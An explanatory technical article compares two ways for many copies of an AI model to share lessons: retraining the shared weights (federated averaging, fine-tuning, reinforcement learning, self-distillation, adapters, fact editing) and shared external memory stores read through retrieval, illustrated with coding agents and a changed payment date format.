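# Shared weight updates and shared external memory as ways for many AI instances to learn together

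## The two channels and what tells them apart

Companies that offer an AI model run many copies of it at once, each working on a different task. When one copy learns something useful during a task, the lesson can reach the others in two ways. The company can train the model further on the pooled experience of all its copies, which changes the model itself. Or the copy can write the lesson into a shared store, such as a collection of notes, that other copies consult while they work.

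### Why copies do not learn from one another

A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed while the model is in use. The model uses its weights to calculate how probable each possible next token (a word or part of one) is, given the text so far. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A coding agent is a language model inside a program that carries out some of the text as commands, such as opening a file or running a test, and adds the results to the text. The model's context is all the text it can use at a given moment. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own task and context. Instances that learn from one another's experience form a collective.

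Instances of a model share their weights but not their contexts. Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, describes an agent as weights plus context, so two instances of one model can behave like different agents. An error message in the context can change what an instance does for the rest of its task, and in that sense the instance has learned. But running the model doesn't change its weights, so no trace of the error remains once the task ends and the context is discarded. Another instance that starts a minute later will repeat the mistake unless the lesson is passed to it. Every session of Claude Code, a coding agent, starts with an empty context window, according to Anthropic's documentation. GitHub offers a memory for its Copilot agents so that users don't have to keep explaining their coding conventions or maintain long instruction files by hand.

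The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* that a large group of AI copies could outperform separate workers, partly because the copies could merge what millions of them have learned, though he is only 25% sure of the overall picture. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) again lists sharing knowledge across copies as a key advantage of future systems, but he expects learning on the job to improve gradually, without giving the first company to achieve it a runaway lead.

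Suppose ten thousand copies of a coding agent each complete 100 tasks a day. One copy finds that a payment service has stopped accepting dates written as 05/12/2026 and now requires 2026-12-05. Another works out a good procedure for finding out why tests fail intermittently when the code hasn't changed. The date format is a short-lived fact that matters only to tasks involving that service and may stop being true the next time the service changes. The debugging procedure is a lasting skill, useful in almost any project that has tests.

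### Write, spread, read, correct

A channel for lessons like these needs four operations. Writing turns an experience into a lasting form, spreading delivers it to the other instances, reading applies it to a particular task, and correcting changes or removes it once it is wrong or out of date. Surveys of agent memory use similar lists. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a loop of writing, managing and reading, and *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes formation, evolution and retrieval. Neither list has a separate step for spreading, which hardly matters for one agent with one memory but is a large part of the problem for ten thousand copies.

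Du's formula for a single step of an agent's work, slightly simplified, shows the places where a lesson can lodge:

action = π_θ(x, R(M, x), g)

Here x is the agent's current input, g its goals and M its memory. R(M, x) is what the agent retrieves from memory for that input, and π_θ is the model with weights θ. Further training changes θ. Adding an entry to a shared store changes M, but the entry affects the action only if R retrieves it.

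One way to share the new date format is through a weight update. Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its Composer model this way by retraining it on live use. The company collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current version and reduces them to reward signals, which score how well the model's behaviour worked. The failed payment and the successful retry would be a few lines in that data. Cursor then calculates an adjustment to all the weights. If training picks up the lesson at all, the model becomes more likely to use the new format when it writes code for that service, though nobody has written the lesson down.

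Spreading means testing that the new version has not become worse at something else, then putting it into service. The whole cycle takes Cursor about five hours. Reading requires no separate step, because every instance uses the altered weights in every calculation, including the great majority that have nothing to do with payments. That makes the update awkward to correct. If the payment service goes back to the old format, there is no line to delete, so the company has to train again on fresh examples or return to an earlier version of the model and lose whatever else the update taught.

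GitHub (2026) built a store for its Copilot agents in which the same operations look quite different. When an agent discovers something that is likely to matter later, it calls a storage tool to save an entry with a subject, a fact, a reason and citations to the lines of code that support the fact. For the date format, the fact might read "the payment service accepts dates only as YYYY-MM-DD", with a citation to the file that builds the payment request. The difficulty is judging what to store. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) explains that an agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next.

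The entry spreads with almost no work, since any Copilot agent that later starts a session on the same repository (a project's collection of code) can receive it. In GitHub's example, a code-review agent notices how a project names its log files, a coding agent follows the convention in a new service, and a command-line agent uses it to find the right log. GitHub keeps each entry within its repository for privacy, so copies working on other projects would keep sending the payment service the wrong dates. Shared weights have no such boundary, which is why Letta warns that training on everyone's experience risks leaking one user's private data to another.

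The software takes the most recent entries for the repository and puts them into the new session's context. Selecting entries from a store and placing them in a context is called retrieval, and an entry that isn't retrieved doesn't help with the task. The agent has to check the cited code before it relies on an entry. If the code contradicts the entry, GitHub encourages the agent in its instructions to store a corrected version. GitHub also deletes entries that go unused for 28 days, and repository owners can remove entries by hand.

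The date format shows a gap in this check. The fact concerns an outside service, but the citation points to the project's own code. If the service changes the format again, the cited lines will still exist and match the entry, so the check can pass a note that is no longer true. A failed payment would reveal the error.

### Parameters or input, selected or always present

The two channels differ in whether a lesson changes the model's parameters or its input, and in whether the instance, or software acting for it, must select the lesson at run time, while the work is going on. A weight update changes the parameters and needs no selection, while a retrieved note changes the input and must be selected. The first difference largely determines how hard a lesson is to write and correct, and the second determines whether it can be missing when needed. The two differences often go together in this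 way, but several common arrangements combine them differently.

| Case | What the lesson changes | Selection at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Weight update sent to all instances | Parameters | None |
| Entry retrieved from a shared store | Input | Needed |
| Playbook loaded for every task | Input | None |
| Adapter loaded for some tasks | Added parameters | Needed |
| Change to the agent's surrounding code | Neither, in the plain case | None if the code always runs |
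| Cartridge | Trained numbers in the place of input | Needed once there are several |

A playbook is a set of written instructions, revised from experience, that every instance has in its context for every task. Claude Code has a similar file, CLAUDE.md, which loads at the start of each session and which a team can share along with its project's code. An instance doesn't need to retrieve the date format if it is in such a file, but it may still fail to use that format. Anthropic describes these files as context that Claude tries to follow, without a guarantee, and warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between conflicting instructions.

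Space is also limited. Anthropic recommends keeping each file under 200 lines, because Claude follows longer ones less well, and tells users to move instructions that matter only to part of a project into rules and "skills" that load on demand. Those instructions then have to be selected before Claude can use them. The notes Claude keeps for itself are divided in a similar way. The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index, whichever comes first, load in every session, while the files with the details load only when Claude opens them. If the date format were moved from the index to a detail file, Claude would have to select that file before it could use the lesson, even though the wording would be the same.

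An adapter is a small set of trained weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W, so the layer computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices are 16 numbers wide, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million for a full update.

Suppose the company trains an adapter on the procedure for intermittent test failures. If every instance uses it for every task, it is effectively a weight update. If instances load it only for test failures, the system needs a switch that recognises them. Hu and colleagues describe systems with such a switch. One of them, WISE, keeps edited knowledge in a second set of parameters and chooses between the two sets as it answers. Another, ELDER, holds several LoRA adapters and learns to select or blend them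 according to the input. Adding a lesson to such an adapter requires training, and the lesson can still go unused if the switch chooses wrongly. However, engineers can remove the adapter without changing the underlying model.

The agent's surrounding code can carry a lesson without any help from the model. Suppose someone, perhaps one of the agents, adds a function that rewrites every date on its way to the payment service. Payments will then go through even if the model keeps producing the old format. Claude Code supports such fixes through hooks, which are commands that run at set points, such as before each commit, whatever Claude decides to do. A skill library, which is a store of reusable procedures, could contain the same lines of code, but an instance would have to choose to call them. A change to the surrounding code is written, spread and corrected like any other entry in a shared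 store, because it is a file that people and agents can open and edit. It resembles a weight update only in how it is read, because it applies whether or not the instance is aware of it.

Cartridges are the hardest case to assign to one of the two channels. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich et al., 2025) introduced them to reduce the memory needed to use long documents. When a model reads a document, its layers compute a key and a value for each token, both lists of numbers, and store them in a working memory called the KV cache. To produce the next token, the model compares its current state with all the keys and averages the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best. The cache grows with the length of the text, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters needs 84 gigabytes of memory to answer one question about a 128,000-token text.

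A cartridge is a much shorter cache whose keys and values come from training. The model first generates and answers questions about the document. Training then uses a form of distillation, adjusting the cartridge's keys and values until the model with the cartridge gives nearly the same next-token probabilities as the model with the real text in its context. The model's own weights don't change. On long-document tests, Eyuboglu and colleagues matched the quality of having the text in context with 38.6 times less memory. They correctly describe the cartridge both as an adapter and as a way to make the model behave as if the document were in its context. Training sets the keys and values, as it does for parameters, but they occupy the place where input would be, so the lesson can't be classified cleanly as a change to parameters or a change to input.

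A single cartridge for a whole collection of documents needs no selection, but changing one document means encoding the entire collection again. *Cartridges at Scale* (Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert, 2026) instead gives each document its own cartridge and uses a retriever to choose among them, much as it would choose notes from a store.

Loading every cartridge at once did not remove the need to choose among them when each had been trained separately. On multiple-choice questions about 20 fictional patients, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.6% with only the right patient's cartridge loaded and 26.0% with all 20, where guessing among the five options would give 20%. Training the cartridges in one another's presence raised the score with all 20 to 77.8%. Eyuboglu and colleagues had reported that separately trained cartridges could work side by side, but that result evidently does not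 extend to a collection like this one. Even a single cartridge may need to be turned off for some questions. *Cartridges++* (2026) reports that a loaded cartridge can spoil answers to questions unrelated to its document, and one of its remedies is a router that decides for each question whether to use the cartridge.

In the running example, the payment service's manual might be stored in a cartridge that all ten thousand copies can load. When the date format changes, someone has to retrain the cartridge, whereas if the manual were stored as text, they would only have to edit one line.

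## Learning by updating the weights all instances share

### From logs to a new model

A company that wants its instances to learn through weight updates starts with their logs. The ten thousand coding agents in the running example complete a million tasks a day. Engineers split the logs into episodes. Each episode contains a task, the steps an instance took and any evidence of how the task turned out, such as test results or a user's complaint.

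Most episodes show the model doing what it could already do, and leaving them in the training data reduces how much it learns from the rest. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small language models from scratch on invented biographies, which let them calculate how much the models had learned. When the training text contained seven tokens of junk for each useful one, and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Putting a special token in front of each useful passage reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold, so labeling good sources helps even if some junk gets past the filter.

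A filter can also remove the information the model needs to learn. If engineers keep only the episodes that went smoothly, they lose the episode with the failed payment and successful retry, which may be the only one where the new date format appears.

The next step is to attach a learning signal, which tells the training program which outputs to make more probable. The program turns the signal into a loss L(θ), a number that is high when the model does badly by that signal. It then computes the gradient ∇L(θ), which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Training moves each weight a small step the other way:

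θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. With a rate of 0.001, a weight of 0.500 whose gradient is 2 becomes 0.498. The program updates every weight this way for each batch of episodes.

Before deployment, engineers look for regressions, tasks that the new version does worse than the old one. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, checked their models on six public benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, instruction-following and programming. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) describes a stricter check for a model that learns in stages. After each stage, the researchers test the model on every stage. They measure forgetting as the average difference between a stage's final score and its score just after the model learned it. Tests can miss damage they weren't designed to measure, so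 a company that wants the model to retain last month's debugging procedure needs a test for it. If the new version passes, the company copies its weights to the servers.

### Pooling the logs or averaging the weights

In central training, all the logs go to one place and one training run uses them. The alternative is federated learning, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed for phones whose owners' typing and photos were too private or too bulky to upload. A server sends the current weights to a sample of devices. Each device trains on its own data and returns its new weights, and the server averages them:

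w_new = Σ_k (n_k / n) w_k

Here w_k is the result from device k, n_k is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total. Suppose two customers run instances on their own machines, and one of the shared weights starts at 0.50. The first customer's instance trains on 100 episodes and moves the weight to 0.90, while the second's trains on 300 and moves it to 0.58. The new shared value is 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.58 = 0.66.

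If every site takes a single gradient step on all its data, averaging the results is the same as taking one step of central training on the pooled data. Federated averaging reduces communication by having each site take many steps between averages, which cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in McMahan and colleagues' experiments. The sites' weights diverge during those steps, so the result is no longer identical to central training.

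Averaging also depends on a common starting point. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, giving each network its own 600 images. Averaging two networks that had started from different random weights produced a bad model, but when both had started from the same weights, the average did much better on the full set of images than either network alone. Instances of one deployed model already start from the same weights.

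Averaging works worse for rare lessons. If one site in ten thousand discovers the new date format and all sites have equally many episodes, averaging shrinks that site's weight change to a ten-thousandth of its size. Central training dilutes the lesson too, but engineers who hold the logs can find the episode and train on it hundreds of times. Engineers whose server receives only weights can't tell that the episode exists.

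A company that runs all the instances in its own data centres usually has the logs already and has fast links between machines, so it gains little from federated averaging. The method suits customers who won't let their logs leave their premises, but it doesn't guarantee privacy. McMahan and colleagues note that for one simple kind of text model, an update can reveal exactly which words a user typed.

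### Three learning signals

The simplest signal is a good episode to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of each token in the episode, given the task and the tokens before it. For a task x and a good response y, the loss is

L(θ) = −Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is everything before it. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, and one at 0.9 adds only 0.1, so training concentrates on what the model didn't expect. From the collective, SFT needs only successful transcripts, with the mistakes cut out or excluded from the loss. Otherwise the model would also learn to send the wrong date before the right one.

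SFT trains a model to copy the form of an episode along with its content. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on medical questions with answers that included no reasoning. The model's responses became about 30% shorter and its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. SFT also gives the model no practice in recovering from its own errors, because the training data contains only situations that arose in someone else's good attempt.

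Reinforcement learning avoids both problems by training on the model's own attempts. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used version, the model makes G attempts y_1 … y_G at the same task and each attempt i earns a reward r_i. The training program compares each reward with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

This quantity is called the advantage. Leaving out a rule that caps the size of each change, training then maximises

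(1/G) Σ_i A_i log π_θ(y_i | x) − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The first part makes attempts with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. The second part penalises the model for moving away from a reference version. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far apart the two versions' probability distributions are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For example, if an attempt earns 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing, and two of eight attempts pass, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

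GRPO therefore requires more than a log, which usually records a single attempt. Someone has to rebuild the task so that the model can try it several times, and the check that assigns the reward has to be reliable. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* reports that GRPO was better than the other methods at replacing outdated facts but sensitive to noise in the reward.

GRPO also can't reward an answer that the model never tries. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, planted secrets in a training set, such as a two-digit code for a fictitious user, and trained the same adapter with SFT and with GRPO. SFT stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and GRPO stored none. Even for the codes that appeared most often, at most ten of the 1,536 answers GRPO sampled per code were right. A coding agent might well try year-month-day within eight attempts,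 so GRPO could teach the new date format, but the agent would almost never guess a new eight-digit account number. If it reads the number in an error message, it can still earn the reward, but training may then strengthen its habit of reading error messages rather than its memory of the number.

Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which Shenfeld and colleagues introduced, needs a good example but no reward. It uses one model in two roles. The teacher has both the task x and a demonstration c in its context, while the student has only the task. The student writes a response, and training brings its token probabilities closer to those the teacher gives at the same points:

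L(θ) = D_KL(π_θ(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c))

Cartridges use the same idea but train a cache instead of the weights. In practice, swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence worked better, and the teacher's weights were a slowly moving average of the student's.

SDFT needs one demonstration per task, which could be the successful retry from a log, and a model that can make good use of it. On a tool-use benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 42% of tasks alone and 100% with the demonstration, so the model with the demonstration could teach the model without it a lot. A 3-billion-parameter model was too weak a teacher, and SDFT did worse than SFT. On science questions, SDFT beat SFT by four points at 7 billion parameters and by seven points at 14 billion.

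Shenfeld and colleagues also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. Training on the raw Wikipedia articles produced only 9% fully correct answers, while SFT on questions and answers about the articles reached 80% and SDFT reached 89%. The low figure for raw text suggests that companies may gain little by training directly on their logs. As a side effect of SDFT, the student sometimes begins an answer with "Based on the text…" when it has no text, because the teacher had one.

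*iSDFT* (2026) points out that SDFT treats the teacher's distribution as the complete solution, with nothing to limit how far the student follows it. This helps only if the demonstration is good. Shenfeld and colleagues used expert demonstrations and left noisy ones, such as ordinary user conversations, for later work.

### Why new training damages old abilities

The same weights serve every task, and that is the root of forgetting. Let g_new be the gradient of the loss on the new data and g_old the gradient of the loss on some old ability. After one small step on the new data, the old loss is approximately

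L_old(θ − η g_new) ≈ L_old(θ) − η (g_old · g_new)

If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, their dot product is positive and the old ability improves as well. If they conflict, the dot product is negative and the old ability gets worse. Suppose a model has two weights, with g_new = (3, 1) and g_old = (−2, 1). Lowering the second weight reduces both losses, but lowering the first reduces the new loss and raises the old one. The dot product is −5, so each step on the new data raises the old loss by about 5η. Because the new data contains no examples of the old task, training on it does not correct this increase. Pasquali, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adapters Initialization via Gradient Surgery for Continual Learning*, link the severity of forgetting to this kind of conflict and reduce forgetting by starting each adapter from directions chosen to limit the conflict.

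The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data so that they also contribute to the gradients. A company that made its own model can do this because it has the original data. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, object that the amount of data to replay keeps growing as the model learns more. Modern models also go through several rounds of training after the first, and each may need replay. Rajesh, Holur and colleagues (2026), in *PANINI*, argue for leaving the weights unchanged and storing new knowledge externally. One of their reasons is that developers have no generally reliable way to train a finished model further and then restore its ability to follow instructions, short of repeating the later rounds or keeping paired versions of the model.

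Training on the model's own outputs also helps, since they are already close to what it would normally produce. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how far each method moved the model's behaviour from the original on the tool-use task, and found a KL divergence of 1.26 for ordinary SFT and 0.68 for the SDFT teacher. When they taught one model three skills in turn, it lost each skill while learning the next under SFT but kept all three under SDFT.

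*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* partly confirms this with a different model, Qwen3-8B, which learned tool use, financial questions and biology in sequence. SDFT was the only one of the eight methods to finish with all three scores at or above their starting points. However, the distillation methods were weak at replacing outdated facts. Some of SDFT's weakness may come from the set-up, because its teacher was the model from the previous stage, which pulls the student towards its old answers. Even so, there is a real tension between keeping old knowledge and replacing it, because when a payment service changes its date format, the company wants the model to forget the old one.

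Lin and colleagues instead changed where the model stores what it learns. They replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory layer, a table of a million slots, each with a trainable key and value. For each token, the layer finds the slots whose keys best match the model's current state and blends their values. Each token uses only a tiny part of the table, so in principle a new fact can go into slots that other tasks hardly use.

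Training every slot that a new fact activated still caused forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore ranked the slots with a formula that search engines use to find a document's distinctive words:

score(i) = (share of this batch's reads that go to slot i) × log((|B| + 1) / (b_i + 1))

B is a set of 1,000 batches of ordinary text, |B| is the number of batches, and b_i is the number that use slot i. A slot that every batch uses scores zero, however often the new fact activates it, while a slot that only nine batches use has its share multiplied by 4.6. Training then changed only the 500 slots with the highest scores.

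The model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another and was tested for forgetting on a separate set of questions, Natural Questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA, and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, for the same amount learned. The first two figures come from a harsh test, in which each batch contained only paraphrases of one fact. With longer and more varied documents, full fine-tuning and LoRA learned much better, though they still forgot more than the sparse method.

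Most deployed models lack the memory layer that Lin and colleagues' model had from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to already trained models and also finds that they learn quickly and forget little, while full fine-tuning severely damaged mathematical reasoning. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* reports a similar result on a half-billion-parameter model, where two measures of general ability stayed within about a point of the original model's scores. The gain on the new task, a medical exam, was only 2.5 points, so this is weak evidence that a model can learn a lot this way and keep its old abilities, and all three studies used small models.

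Low-rank adapters restrict an update in another way, but the LoRA result above shows that the restriction alone isn't enough. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) derives equations for how forgetting depends on an adapter's rank, the width of its thin matrices. Raising the rank helps with the new task only until the rank matches that task's complexity, but forgetting keeps growing. Experiments on small image-recognition networks showed the same pattern. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) finds that adapters in language models use far fewer independent directions than their rank allows. Adding a penalty that spreads the update more evenly improved prediction of Wikipedia text at every tested rank of 16 or more, while barely reducing the new learning. The two findings seem to conflict, since extra directions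 increase forgetting in the first paper but using more of them helps in the second. They may be compatible if a small change in many directions disturbs the model less than a large change in a few, but neither paper settles that for large models.

Other methods keep lessons in separate weights. *JumpLoRA* (Dragomir, Pintilie and colleagues, 2026) sets many of an adapter's entries to zero so that different tasks change different weights. *MemSFT* (Wang, 2026) puts specialist knowledge in a separate set of parameters. *Latent-LoRA* (2026) gives each task its own adapter and freezes the earlier ones, which prevents direct interference but again requires a router at run time.

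### Changing a single fact

Retraining is a clumsy way to correct one date format, so researchers have looked for ways to edit a fact directly. The best-known methods treat certain layers as a lookup table in which an internal pattern for the subject, the key k, produces a pattern for the answer. To install a new answer v, the editor changes the layer's weight matrix W to

W + (v − Wk)uᵀ

where u is a list of numbers chosen so that uᵀk = 1. The layer then gives exactly v for the key k. For any other key k′ its output shifts by (v − Wk)(uᵀk′), which is zero only if u and k′ have nothing in common. An edit to the payment service can therefore slightly change what the model associates with a similar service.

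*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a review of work on agents that learn after deployment, reports that successful edits to the weights can still degrade unrelated abilities. It adds that a lesson spread across the weights has no clear boundary, which makes it much harder to set an expiry date for the lesson or trace its source.

Undoing an edit is also difficult. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) presents a way to remove chosen edits while keeping the others. It worked well on two models, with 6 and 7 billion parameters, when the edits had changed a single layer. On the smaller model, it did relatively poorly with editing methods that spread each change over several layers. When the researchers removed 50 edits at once on one benchmark, editing the facts back to their original values destroyed substantially more of the remaining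 edits than the new method did. A company that patched its model every time an outside service changed would face this problem repeatedly.

### How much the weights can hold

In theory, the shared weights could fill up. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated how much a model's weights can hold by training models on millions of invented facts, each made up of a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person's birthday. They drew the facts at random, so they knew how many bits it would take to record them. They then calculated the minimum number of bits a trained model must store to answer as accurately as it did. After enough training, models across a wide range of sizes and designs stored about two bits per parameter.

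At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters could store 140 billion bits of knowledge, or 17.5 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more facts than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. Storing each parameter in 8 bits didn't reduce the capacity, but 4-bit storage cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

If each of the million daily tasks in the running example produced a new 10-bit fact, enough to pick out one of 1,024 possibilities, an empty 70-billion-parameter model would take about 38 years to fill up. Tan and colleagues estimate that a typical adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model can hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. At the same rate, it would be full in eight days. It could also hold many private details from the training data, which matters to anyone who shares adapters.

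Other studies have measured capacities different from two bits per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured about 3.6 bits per parameter using random text. Tan and colleagues found 3.95 for full fine-tuning of a tiny model and between 2.0 and 3.4 for adapters on the same model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) obtained about 0.8 with random labels. Across that range, a 70-billion-parameter model would hold between 7 and 35 gigabytes.

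These numbers are all upper limits on how much arbitrary information a model can store. They don't measure how much room is left in a model that has already learned from trillions of tokens, or how much room a skill takes up. A debugging procedure, for example, has no obvious size in bits, since it may mostly recombine things the model already knows.

Capacity also doesn't determine how quickly a model learns a fact. Models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to store two bits per parameter, and with 100 exposures they stored only one. A model that isn't near its capacity needs fewer exposures. In Tan and colleagues' experiment with planted secrets, SFT stored 5.4 of the 6.6 bits in a two-digit code after 12 exposures. After three exposures to an eight-digit code, it had stored only 4.5 of 26.4 bits. The collective in the example is likely to have trouble repeating rare lessons enough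 times long before its weights reach capacity.

### Facts that work in only one direction

A model can store a fact and still fail to use it when a question reverses it. For example, a model that has learned in training that the payment service requires year-month-day dates may not name that service when a developer asks which services require them. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines it as the inability of a model that has learned "A R B" to complete "B R⁻¹ …" with A, where R is a relation and R⁻¹ is its proper inverse. The inverse must be valid. "Every dog is a mammal" doesn't imply that every mammal is a dog, so it is correct for a model not to reverse that statement.

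The cause is what the model is trained to predict. Training on text that names the service before the format raises the probability of the format given the service. The model never has to predict the service from the format, so no gradient strengthens that link. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this explanation in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They trained models on most of the facts in both orders, so that the models could learn that the relations were reversible, and on the rest in only one order. With ordinary next-token training, Gemma-3 4B scored close to 0% on the missing direction.

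Coda-Forno and colleagues then hid parts of each fact and trained the model to restore them, which raised its accuracy to 45% on facts about invented celebrities and 17% on nonsense words. When they never hid the first item, so that the model never had to predict it, accuracy went back to zero. Even where the training worked, the model's internal patterns for a fact and its reverse were no more closely related than those for unrelated facts, so it seems to have stored the fact twice.

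The failure persists in larger models and other designs. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on the celebrity facts, and the model still failed to reverse them, even with up to 16 attempts. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that reversal failures also occur in models that fill in text in any order, and that an edit can change a fact in one direction but not the other. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so they can't show how often those models fail.

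Combining two stored facts is hard for a related reason. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces the failure to a mismatch between layers. The lower layers work out the intermediate item, but the upper layers have mostly learned to turn that item into an answer rather than use it to look up the next fact. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a later paper in the series that Allen-Zhu and Li began, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens. Only the largest runs began to combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step, and even then 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of the advantage over guessing. The paper adds that larger models may well do better.

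Written reasoning solves much of this second problem. Chaudhry and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Gemini to recall relevant facts in writing before it answered. Gemini then combined pairs of facts it had learned in training about as well as when they were all in its context, even for facts from a dataset that the reinforcement learning hadn't covered. It improved less on pure reversals. For these, it would list people it remembered, recall each one's description and stop when one matched, which works only if it lists the right person and checks the match correctly.

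The other remedy is to add the missing direction to the training data. In Chaudhry and colleagues' tests, adding such examples for one dataset helped with pure reversals in that dataset but not in another. The lesson about dates would need its own reversed sentence, starting with the format and ending with the payment service, and so would every later lesson that someone might need to look up in reverse.

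## Learning through a store that all instances can read

A model that has a fact in its context can normally use it in both directions. An instance with a note about the payment service in its context can say which date format the service requires and which service requires that format. *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues, 2026) gives the reversal curse as one reason to keep what agents learn in external storage. External storage has this advantage only when the note reaches the instance that needs it.

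### From an experience to an entry in use

Suppose a coding agent's payment fails, then goes through when the agent tries another date format. The agent can save what it learned to a shared store as text, such as the full log, a one-sentence lesson or a function that converts dates.

The store's software then indexes the text so that a search can find it. It cuts long texts into pieces, because a search that returned a whole day's log would be little help, and gives each piece a key. The search compares the query with the keys and returns the matching text, called the value, for the instance to read. A key can differ from its value. For example, the key for the date function might be a plain description of what it does.

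When another instance needs help, the software turns that instance's situation into a query, compares the query with the keys and copies the values of the best few matches into the instance's context. Some systems search once, at the start of a task. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to decide at each step whether to search, because constant searching can fill the context with irrelevant guidance.

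The instance then uses the entry as it would any other text in its context, with no guarantee that the model will follow it.

### Three ways to search

Most stores search with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model calculates from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Suppose a store has three entries and an instance searches for "invoice rejected: invalid due date", which has the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0). For each entry, the search multiplies each number in the query's embedding by the number in the same position in the entry's embedding, then adds up the products.

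| Entry | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The payment service requires every date as YYYY-MM-DD | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96 |
| If a test fails only sometimes, rerun it alone with a fixed random seed | (0, 0.28, 0.96) | 0 + 0.22 + 0 = 0.22 |
| Each log file has the date in its name | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0 + 0.64 + 0 = 0.64 |

The first entry ranks highest even though it doesn't contain the word "invoice". In this invented example, the first number stands for payments, the second for dates and the third for software maintenance. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, few of which have such a clear meaning. If the system retrieves two entries instead of one, the instance also gets the useless note about log files. A plain search like this always returns something, even when the store has nothing relevant.

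In a store with millions of entries, comparing the query with every key takes too long. The usual shortcut links each key to others near it, so the search can move from neighbour to neighbour towards the query and check only a small part of the store. This can miss a good match. Yamanaka and colleagues point out that it also suits questions that need one or two entries better than questions that need every relevant entry.

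Keyword search compares the words themselves. It gives more weight to rare words, as does the formula that picked out slots in sparse memory fine-tuning. In a simple version, an entry scores log(N/n) for each word it shares with the query, where N is the number of entries in the store and n is the number that contain the word. Two of the three entries contain "date", so the word adds log(3/2), or 0.41, to an entry's score. The query about the invoice shares only that word with the first and third entries, so they tie. Adding "payment" to the query, which only the first entry contains, raises that entry's score to 1.50. BM25, a widely used version, also adjusts for repeated words and entry length.

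*Human-inspired Perspectives* (2024), a survey of long-term memory in AI generally, favours embeddings because they match meanings. Coding agents, however, often need an exact string, such as an error code or a function name. Keyword search finds these easily, while an embedding search may return entries about errors in general.

An instance can also browse the store itself, as Claude does when it opens the detail files behind its index of notes. It lists the file names, opens a promising file, searches for a string and tries another word if the first finds nothing. For the rejected invoice, it might open a file called "payments" because it understands that invoices involve payments. Browsing uses more compute than an embedding search because it takes several steps instead of one, and it works badly if the files have uninformative names.

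### What to put in the store

The first stores of this kind held documents that people had written. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and trained a search model together with a language model. The probability of choosing passage z for question x was

p(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x))

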